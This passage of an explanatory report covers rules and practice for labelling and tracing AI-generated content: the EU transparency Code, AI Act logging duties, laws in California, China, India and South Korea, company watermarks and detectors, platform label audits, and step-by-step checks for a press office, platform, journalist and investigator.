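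The preamble to the EU AI Act mentions logging and fingerprints as possible techniques, alongside watermarks, metadata and cryptography. The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) gave them a firm role, proposing that signatories "will" maintain fingerprints or logs where necessary to make up for deficiencies in the other marks. Since every mark has deficiencies, a regulator could have read this as a duty for nearly all signatories.

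By March 2026, the duty to use fingerprinting and logging had been dropped. The European Commission described both as optional when it announced the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. In the draft's introduction, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained that they had made voluntary any measures that went beyond the AI Act.

| Measure | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
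|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints or logs | Required where necessary | Optional, and not sufficient alone |
| Forensic detection | Required of providers of certain models | Optional |
| Record of human and AI edits | Required where technically possible | Encouraged |
| Button for adding a visible label | Required, and switched on by default | Encouraged |
| Marks built into open-weight models | Required | No such requirement; marking at model level encouraged |

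The final Code also restricts providers that choose to log. They may store only output data, and users must have control over what the provider logs, how it stores the data and for how long. These limits protect privacy but make a log less useful as evidence. Someone who wanted to deny making the flood picture could have asked the provider not to keep a copy. The drafters were probably right to make logging optional, given how many innocent conversations a full archive would contain.

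The loss of built-in marks for open-weight models leaves a larger gap. According to the first draft's glossary, the security of such marks is "inherently limited" because the secret key has to be distributed with the model in some form. Dropping the requirement was therefore realistic, but the Code doesn't replace it with anything of similar reach.

### What signing brings

The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so a day later. Companies can now use the Code anywhere in the EU to show that they comply with Article 50. Signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance, and authorities can still investigate.

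The European Commission stresses that the Code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. But Reed Smith expects companies that don't sign to face more requests for information, and notes that authorities may treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that don't sign must also work out for themselves what "effective" or "robust" means, and defend their interpretation.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, around half of them small and recent companies. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that had signed both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance are not on the list. They have the same legal duties as everyone else when they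 offer generators in the EU, but they have not committed to meeting them this way.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking their output. This grace period covered only machine-readable marking. Chatbot notices and deepfake labels were due in August, and a generator launched after 2 August had to mark its output from the first day. The grace period is now over, so an unmarked picture from an older generator may be a breach of the Act, unless the provider made it detectable in another way or an exception applies.

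### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's real logging duties are in a different chapter and serve a different purpose. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, grade students or decide who receives public benefits. Three articles divide the work:

| Article | Who is responsible | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
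| 19 | The provider, when it controls the logs | Keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, when it controls the logs | The same minimum, along with human oversight and monitoring |

The logged events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and notice when someone has changed it substantially. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires the logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act gives no such list for other high-risk systems, and none of the three articles requires a hash chain or a copy held by an outside auditor.

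Six months is short for some disputes. A rejected job applicant may take longer than that to suspect discrimination and find a lawyer, and by then the employer could lawfully have deleted the log. Other laws take precedence over the six-month minimum and may require a longer period or, in the case of data protection law, limit how long an organisation keeps personal data.

These duties do not apply yet either. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Both deadlines were originally earlier, the first in August 2026.

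Even then, the assistant that sent 40,000 flood alerts would probably fall outside the rules. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that prioritise emergency calls or dispatch rescuers, but emailing a warning to residents does not clearly count as either. If so, the AI Act would not require the press office to keep the log that shows what went wrong.

### California and China bring in the platforms

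California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose publicly accessible generator has more than a million monthly users. They must let users add a visible disclosure and must always embed a hidden one. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the hidden disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Companies must also provide a free detection tool. The law covers images, audio and video but not text.

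A press office in California could decline the visible disclosure without breaching the Act, which places no labelling duty on people who publish the picture. The state's choice protects users' freedom, but viewers must rely on a hidden signal unless a website displays it.

Lawmakers addressed that weakness in October 2025 with a second law, AB 853. From 1 January 2027, any social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or search engine with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what it reveals and, where feasible, avoid knowingly removing it. Sites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer a generator that lacks the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must give users the option to embed a hidden record of the device and the time in what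 they capture, and must turn that option on by default.

These duties would bar a network from routinely stripping the manifest from the original flood picture, but they would not help with a screenshot. Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts separately, so a single breach lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. This may concern a small developer more than a company the size of Google.

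China's labelling measures go furthest in making platforms judge what they distribute. Generators must put a visible label on output that could confuse people, and a hidden tag in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. Platforms then check each upload and choose between three notices:

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden tag in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
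| No tag, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The cropped flood picture would fall in the last row if the platform's software detected any sign of AI generation. China has in effect sided with those who want the public to see weaker signals. It has tried to limit the harm with graded wording, but viewers may not notice the difference between "may be" and "suspected".

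A user can ask a Chinese provider for output without the visible label. The provider may agree if it explains the user's own labelling duties and keeps a log, including who received the content, for at least six months. This is the clearest case in the five jurisdictions of an internal log replacing visible disclosure. It lets a film studio use images that have no visible label, and gives the authorities a record of everyone who asked for them.

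### India and South Korea

India's rules of February 2026 apply to online intermediaries, which include many AI services as well as social networks. A service that lets people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them prominently and embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. Ordinary editing, such as adjusting colours or compressing a file, does not count as creating synthetic content. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer and label the content if it is synthetic.

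A platform that knowingly lets through content without a required label can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post. There is no fixed fine for a missing label, but losing this protection could be far more serious than a fine. The risk gives a cautious platform a reason to label anything doubtful, including real photographs.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has the least demanding technical requirements. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using it and label the output. For most output, a machine-readable label is enough if the company also informs the user at least once in text or speech. Realistic deepfakes need a disclosure that people can clearly recognise, though artistic works are allowed more freedom. The duties fall on companies that provide AI products or services, so a Korean press office that only used a generator would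 not have to label its picture under this law. Fines for failing to give notice can reach 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

### Can a law demand a mark that nobody can remove?

Critics object that nobody could comply with the literal wording of some of these laws. California requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and India requires "permanent" metadata, but ordinary software can delete metadata and no known watermark resists every attacker.

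The laws mostly avoid this by limiting the duty to what is technically feasible. California applies this limit to the permanence of both its visible and hidden disclosures, India applies it to embedding metadata, and Article 50 requires providers' solutions to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. China instead forbids people to maliciously remove, alter or forge labels, which is a rule they can obey.

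The objection applies most strongly to India's rules, which also forbid a service to enable the removal of its labels or metadata. This prohibition has no feasibility clause. A reasonable reading is that a company must not offer a button that removes them. On a stricter reading, even an export function that discards metadata could be a breach, even if the company did not intend it to remove anything.

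A feasibility clause keeps the law from requiring the impossible, but somebody has to decide what is feasible. A provider should not be able to claim that a plain tag is the best it can do just because no mark is permanent. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, some image watermarks survived crops that others did not, so a regulator could reasonably ask why a provider's own watermark does not survive the same crops.

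The EU's Code makes this kind of comparison easier by listing what providers must test for, including compression, cropping, screenshots, photographs of a screen, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and deliberate removal and copying of marks. Signatories must meet the standard with all their techniques combined, so signed metadata and a watermark can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. But the Code sets no maximum error rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review.

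Independent benchmarks for images are already good enough to show when a provider has chosen a poor watermark. Text is harder, because a thorough paraphrase defeats the methods now in use, and a provider could truthfully report that nothing better was feasible. The first enforcement cases will probably depend on what was feasible. If a regulator accepted each company's own tests without comparing them, the requirement that marks be "robust" would mean very little.

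## How do organisations combine the layers in practice?

The largest AI companies now put both a watermark and a signed manifest into many of the images they generate, but often only one of the two into other media. Much of this information is lost or goes unused when people upload the files. In a March 2026 audit of five social platforms, the best two labelled only 67% of the AI content they received. An organisation that publishes AI content therefore needs to add its own label and keep its own record.

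### What Google, OpenAI and Meta apply

OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID watermark for images and audio, while Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal.

| Company | Images | Other media | Public detector accepts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID; manifests from a growing number of tools | SynthID in video, audio and text | Images, video, audio | No text in the public detector |
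| OpenAI | SynthID and a manifest | SynthID in audio; a manifest in PDFs; a text watermark in the EU | Images, audio, PDFs | No public check for text or for old videos |
| Meta | Content Seal | Content Seal | Images, video, audio | No manifests on content from meta.ai in the March 2026 audit |

By May 2026 Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Google also signs photographs taken with its Pixel phones, and Meta plans to label such photographs on Instagram as coming from a camera. In this case the signed record is used to identify genuine photographs rather than synthetic ones.

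A shared watermark makes checking easier because one detector can cover several companies. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Google's public detector covers content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. It does not cover content from Meta. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, adds that Google deletes each upload after the check but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours, which matters to a journalist with a confidential source. Google also forbids bulk queries, so a small platform can't use the free tool to screen everything its users post.

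OpenAI's coverage depends on where and how people use its models. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's text carries a watermark only in the EU, while businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on anywhere. Coverage of OpenAI models that Microsoft distributes through its Azure cloud varies by model.

OpenAI developed its own method for text, called textGrain. It prepares several versions of the model's word probabilities, each favouring different words, and a secret key determines which version to use at each step. The versions average to the original probabilities. The model then draws the next word at random from the chosen version, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.

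OpenAI tested textGrain on answers to 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found 69.0% of the marked texts in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI has since strengthened the mark in the weaker languages, but failing to find a mark is still poor evidence that ChatGPT did not write a text. Few people can run the check, because OpenAI accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions. This access looks narrower than what the EU Code calls for, since the Code says journalists should be able to use a restricted text detector.

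OpenAI has also become more careful about what a positive result means. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), published when OpenAI launched its public checking tool in May, shows a result confirming that OpenAI's tools had generated the image. OpenAI's help page now describes a positive result as a sign that one of its tools "likely processed" the content, and warns that this does not show how much AI contributed. The newer wording is better, since a photograph retouched with AI can contain the same signals as an image generated entirely by AI.

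Meta announced its approach to labelling in February 2024 and opened a public preview of its detector in July 2026. Reuters tested the detector on 40 pictures from Muse Image, Meta's new generator. The detector recognised all the originals but missed 55% of them after they were cropped to between a third and a half of their size, according to the Reuters report in GDN Online. With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 70%. According to EBU (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's guide to detectors for newsrooms, Meta replied that the watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping may remove it. If the press office had used Muse Image, the detector would have had roughly an even chance of missing the cropped flood picture.

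None of the three companies describes its public tool as searching a log of past outputs. OpenAI ran an internal search for its Sora videos, but its help page mentions no such search for current products. OpenAI's signals contain nothing about the user or the prompt, so anyone who needs to know who made a picture has to ask for the log.

### A broadcaster signs its own footage

News organisations use signed provenance for a different reason: they want viewers to recognise their genuine material. According to Amazon's cloud division, AWS, Canada's public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, asked it for help adding C2PA manifests to its videos. Amazon already offered a free design for this, but it puts the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file, so anyone who copies only the video doesn't get the manifest.

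A broadcaster would also need a watermark or fingerprint to link copies that lose their manifest to a stored version of it. It would still need a visible notice whenever it used AI-made pictures, because most viewers never open a program to check provenance.

### What happens after upload

Two news organisations have tested whether social platforms use the signals they receive. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in 2025 and again in 2026. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed it had a manifest, and posted it on eight platforms.

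| Test | Uploads | Labelled as AI or synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%); Pinterest did best, with 55% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | YouTube only |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

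None of the eight platforms kept the video's manifest. YouTube's notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and appeared only in the description, which many viewers never open. One clip is too small a sample to show how often platforms remove manifests, but all 200 images in Ali's later test on X had also lost theirs.

Some labels were missing because of the generators rather than the platforms. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add manifests to images and videos from meta.ai, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. IPTC points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every item from OpenAI's models in the March test, so platforms can evidently label well when a file contains a signal that they read. Indicator reports that every platform except Instagram improved, but comparing the two rounds gives only a rough idea of progress because the overall percentages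 depend partly on which generators the testers chose.

These percentages don't count genuine content wrongly labelled as AI-generated. A platform could label all AI content correctly by labelling everything, so a complete audit would also include genuine photographs. Both audit rounds took place before the EU and California rules of August 2026 applied.

The companies' own detectors also have gaps. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 providers of generative AI and could not find one for seven. Only one of the other six providers had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The press office should therefore test the detector for its generator before relying on it.

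### When the layers fail inside an organisation

Ordinary production software can remove a manifest before the content reaches a social platform. AWS describes this problem in live audio, where an AI voice loses its manifest as it passes through separate programs that convert the sound, repackage it for streaming and insert advertisements. AWS's design uses a watermark in the sound to find a stored copy of the manifest. According to AWS, the watermark survives conversion, moderate volume changes and cropping to 10% of the recording, but not time-stretching or moderate noise.

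A press office has the same problem on a smaller scale when its website automatically resizes pictures. The simplest safeguard is to download a picture from the live site and run it through a C2PA validator and the generator's detector. Checking the file on an employee's computer would miss any damage the website does.

A company can also stop supporting a generator while its pictures remain in customers' archives. *Proving Where AI Content Came From*, a Barking Iguana blog post about Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, describes a media company that wants to know months later which pictures in its archive came from AI. Amazon's two image generators, Titan Image Generator and Nova Canvas, added a watermark and a manifest to every picture. According to the post, Amazon has retired both and documents no way to check for the watermark.

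Amazon's pages confirm the retirements. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives 30 June 2026 as the last day of Titan's second version, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 30 September for Nova Canvas. Requests to retired models fail. But Amazon did document the detector. In late August, AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model* still explained step by step how to upload a picture and read the result. It described the detector as a preview available in only two American regions and warned that the latest developer kits lacked the necessary commands.

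Amazon may have removed those instructions after Nova Canvas closed, which would explain the disagreement. The retirement dates apply to the generators, so the detector may still work. A company with such pictures should test one soon and, if the detector works, run the rest through it while that is still possible.

OpenAI's Sora, now discontinued, put hidden marks in its videos, but the detector for them was for internal use only. The company's public tool doesn't accept video, so journalists have tried uploading screenshots of clips instead, according to the EBU. If a Sora clip has lost its manifest and visible logo, outsiders have no dependable way to read any hidden mark that remains.

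Barking Iguana recommends that organisations keep their own record of the model and version, request ID, prompt and hash of the published file for each picture. This record remains useful when a supplier withdraws a product. The hash matches only exact copies, so keeping the picture itself also makes sense.

In the third kind of failure, the label contradicts the log. A writer for The CSCE describes a Facebook post with five family photographs under a single "AI content" label. Facebook explained that a tool had added a signal to the content, but didn't say which photograph contained it. The press office could get the same label after posting five photographs of the real flood, even though its log records only that an employee brightened one of them.

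The log could be wrong too, because an employee may have uploaded a different file from the one recorded. The office should compare the hash of each uploaded file with the log and then run each picture separately through the public detectors. If only the brightened photograph contains a signal, the office can explain that edit in the caption and ask Facebook to review the label. If the log is wrong, the office should correct the caption and add a new log entry, keeping the old one so that an investigator can later see the mistake.

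### Publishing the flood picture

With these failures in mind, the press office could publish its illustration of the flooded street as follows:

1. An employee saves the original file and records the model, request number, prompt, date and hash, as well as the name of the person who approved the picture.
2. The employee resizes the picture in software that supports C2PA, publishes it, and checks the downloaded web version for the manifest and watermark.
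3. The website displays the caption "Illustration made with AI" beside the picture and the "AI" icon on it. The icon works better over the water than in a corner, because anyone who crops it out then loses much of the flood as well.
4. If the office also posts the picture on social media, it declares the use of AI there. Scheduling tools can help with this. Buffer, which publishes posts to several networks, has a switch that triggers each network's own AI label.
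5. The original page stays online with its date and caption, so that people who search for the picture can find it.

Anyone can still take a screenshot, crop it and post it as news, but these steps give people who later encounter the copy several ways to trace it.

### The platform

A social network has to check the cropped copy automatically, within seconds. Its software should first look for a manifest or metadata tag, before any other program compresses the upload. The screenshot has neither, so the software next runs the watermark detectors it has access to.

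If a detector finds a watermark, the network can show a notice such as "This image contains a watermark from provider X. AI may have made or edited it." If no detector finds one, the network can't tell from that result where the image came from, and can only ask the uploader whether AI was involved.

A post about a flood can lead people to evacuate or block a road, so the network should send it to a human reviewer once it spreads widely. The reviewer can search for earlier copies and compare them with the post. The press office can speed this up by reporting the post with a link to its own page. The notice can then be more specific: "Cropped from an AI illustration that the city published on Tuesday." The network has no reason to request the generator's logs for an ordinary post like this one, but it would for an organised hoax with many related pictures.

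### The journalist

A journalist has more time, and can ask questions that software can't:

1. Save the largest available copy, and ask the person who posted it for the original file and any other pictures from the same spot. A real witness often has several.
2. Search the web for earlier versions. This comes before the technical checks because it may lead directly to the city's page, and image search can recognise a crop even when the watermark is gone.
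3. Check the file for a manifest, and then try the public detectors of the main companies. Someone who has a less heavily cropped copy should upload that one.
4. Call the press office, which can confirm the match from its own record within minutes.
5. Find out whether the street has flooded, from residents, the emergency services or a camera on site.

The EBU similarly treats detectors as an initial check that does not replace traditional verification. Journalists should also record each detector's result on a separate line in their notes. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, includes an example result that lists a trusted manifest and a missing watermark as separate findings. If the note said only "AI detected", an editor would not see that difference.

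If the search finds the city's page, the newspaper can report that the picture is a crop of an AI illustration. It still needs the last step, because the real street may have flooded since then. If the search finds nothing but a detector finds a watermark, the newspaper can write that the image contains a watermark from a particular company's AI tools and that it could not confirm where the picture came from. If none of the checks finds anything, the newspaper should say that it could not verify the picture, and probably should not print it.

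It is worth asking the company that runs the generator to search its log if the picture matters, no original has turned up and the other evidence conflicts. The newspaper should send the largest copy it has and ask which dates the search covered.

### The investigator

Suppose the hoax caused a traffic jam that delayed an ambulance, and the council appoints an investigator. The investigator should begin with the logs, because companies may delete them while the investigator is working on other things. The investigator therefore first writes to the press office, the generator's company and the social network to ask them to preserve their records.

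Next, the investigator computes the hash of the press office's original file and compares it with the hashes in the log and the manifest. If all three match, the press office holds the same file that the generator's company signed. The investigator can then lay the cropped copy over the original to see whether every remaining detail matches.

The company can use the request number to look up a single entry in its log instead of comparing a damaged crop with millions of fingerprints. This removes nearly all the risk of a false match. An old copy of the city's page in a public web archive can independently confirm that the caption was there from the start.

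None of the four layers identifies the person who cropped the picture, so the investigator needs the social network's account records, and possibly a court order to get them. The report could then state that the press office generated the picture on Monday and published it with a label on Tuesday, and that a named account posted a crop on Saturday. This would not establish that the account's owner meant to deceive anyone, because the owner may have received the crop from a friend, without the label, and believed it.

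### Wording that the evidence supports

Many errors in public statements about AI content come from adding a conclusion that the check did not test.

| Finding | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| A detector finds provider X's watermark | "We found a marker from provider X, whose tools probably made or edited this image." | "This is fake." |
| No watermark or manifest | "We found no supported signal in this copy." | "This is a real photograph." |
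| A trusted manifest with a matching hash | "Company X signed this file, and the signed content has not changed since." | "This picture shows what happened." |
| A manifest with a different hash | "This copy differs from the signed version." | "Someone altered it to deceive people." |
| Provider X finds no match in its log | "Provider X found no match in its records for these dates." | "Provider X's tools did not make it." |
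| The city's page shows the full picture | "This is a crop of an AI illustration that the city published on Tuesday." | "There was no flood." |

The justified statements are longer and may be hard to fit into a small label. A platform can reasonably use a short notice that links to the details, provided the notice makes no stronger claim than the full statement. For example, "AI tools used" is short and accurate for both an invented street and a retouched photograph, but viewers can't tell from it which of the two they are looking at.

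### What a small organisation should adopt first

Most small organisations should start with a visible label and a simple log, since both take little time or money and neither depends on a supplier. A spreadsheet is enough for the log. An office that publishes 150 AI pictures a year and spends four minutes captioning and logging each one would spend ten hours a year on the work. The spreadsheet should be somewhere several employees can find it, because people often ask about a picture after its author has left.

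The next step is to choose a generator that already adds a watermark and a manifest. This usually takes no extra work for each picture. The office should still test a few files from its live website, and repeat the test whenever it changes generator or redesigns the site. OpenAI's checks for pictures from other people are free within usage limits, and newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for higher limits.

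Signing its own files is a bigger commitment for a small organisation, which needs a certificate that other people's software accepts, a safe place for the secret key, and someone to keep the system running. AWS publishes guidance for signing media in its cloud, but even CBC/Radio-Canada, which is far larger than a city press office, asked Amazon for help. The benefit is also limited while social platforms remove manifests. It should grow if California's rules for large platforms, which apply from January 2027, lead them to keep and display manifests. Until then, a small publisher can get much of the same benefit by keeping the original picture on a well-known website.

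A searchable fingerprint registry should come last, if at all, because it makes sense only for companies that generate or publish very large numbers of pictures. An office with a few hundred pictures can look through them by eye.

Some organisations should follow a different order. A photo agency may need to invest first in signing at the camera, because customers may question whether its pictures are authentic. An organisation whose AI system sends alerts or makes payments should start with the activity log, because a caption on a flood alert would not help anyone find out why the system sent it to 40,000 people.
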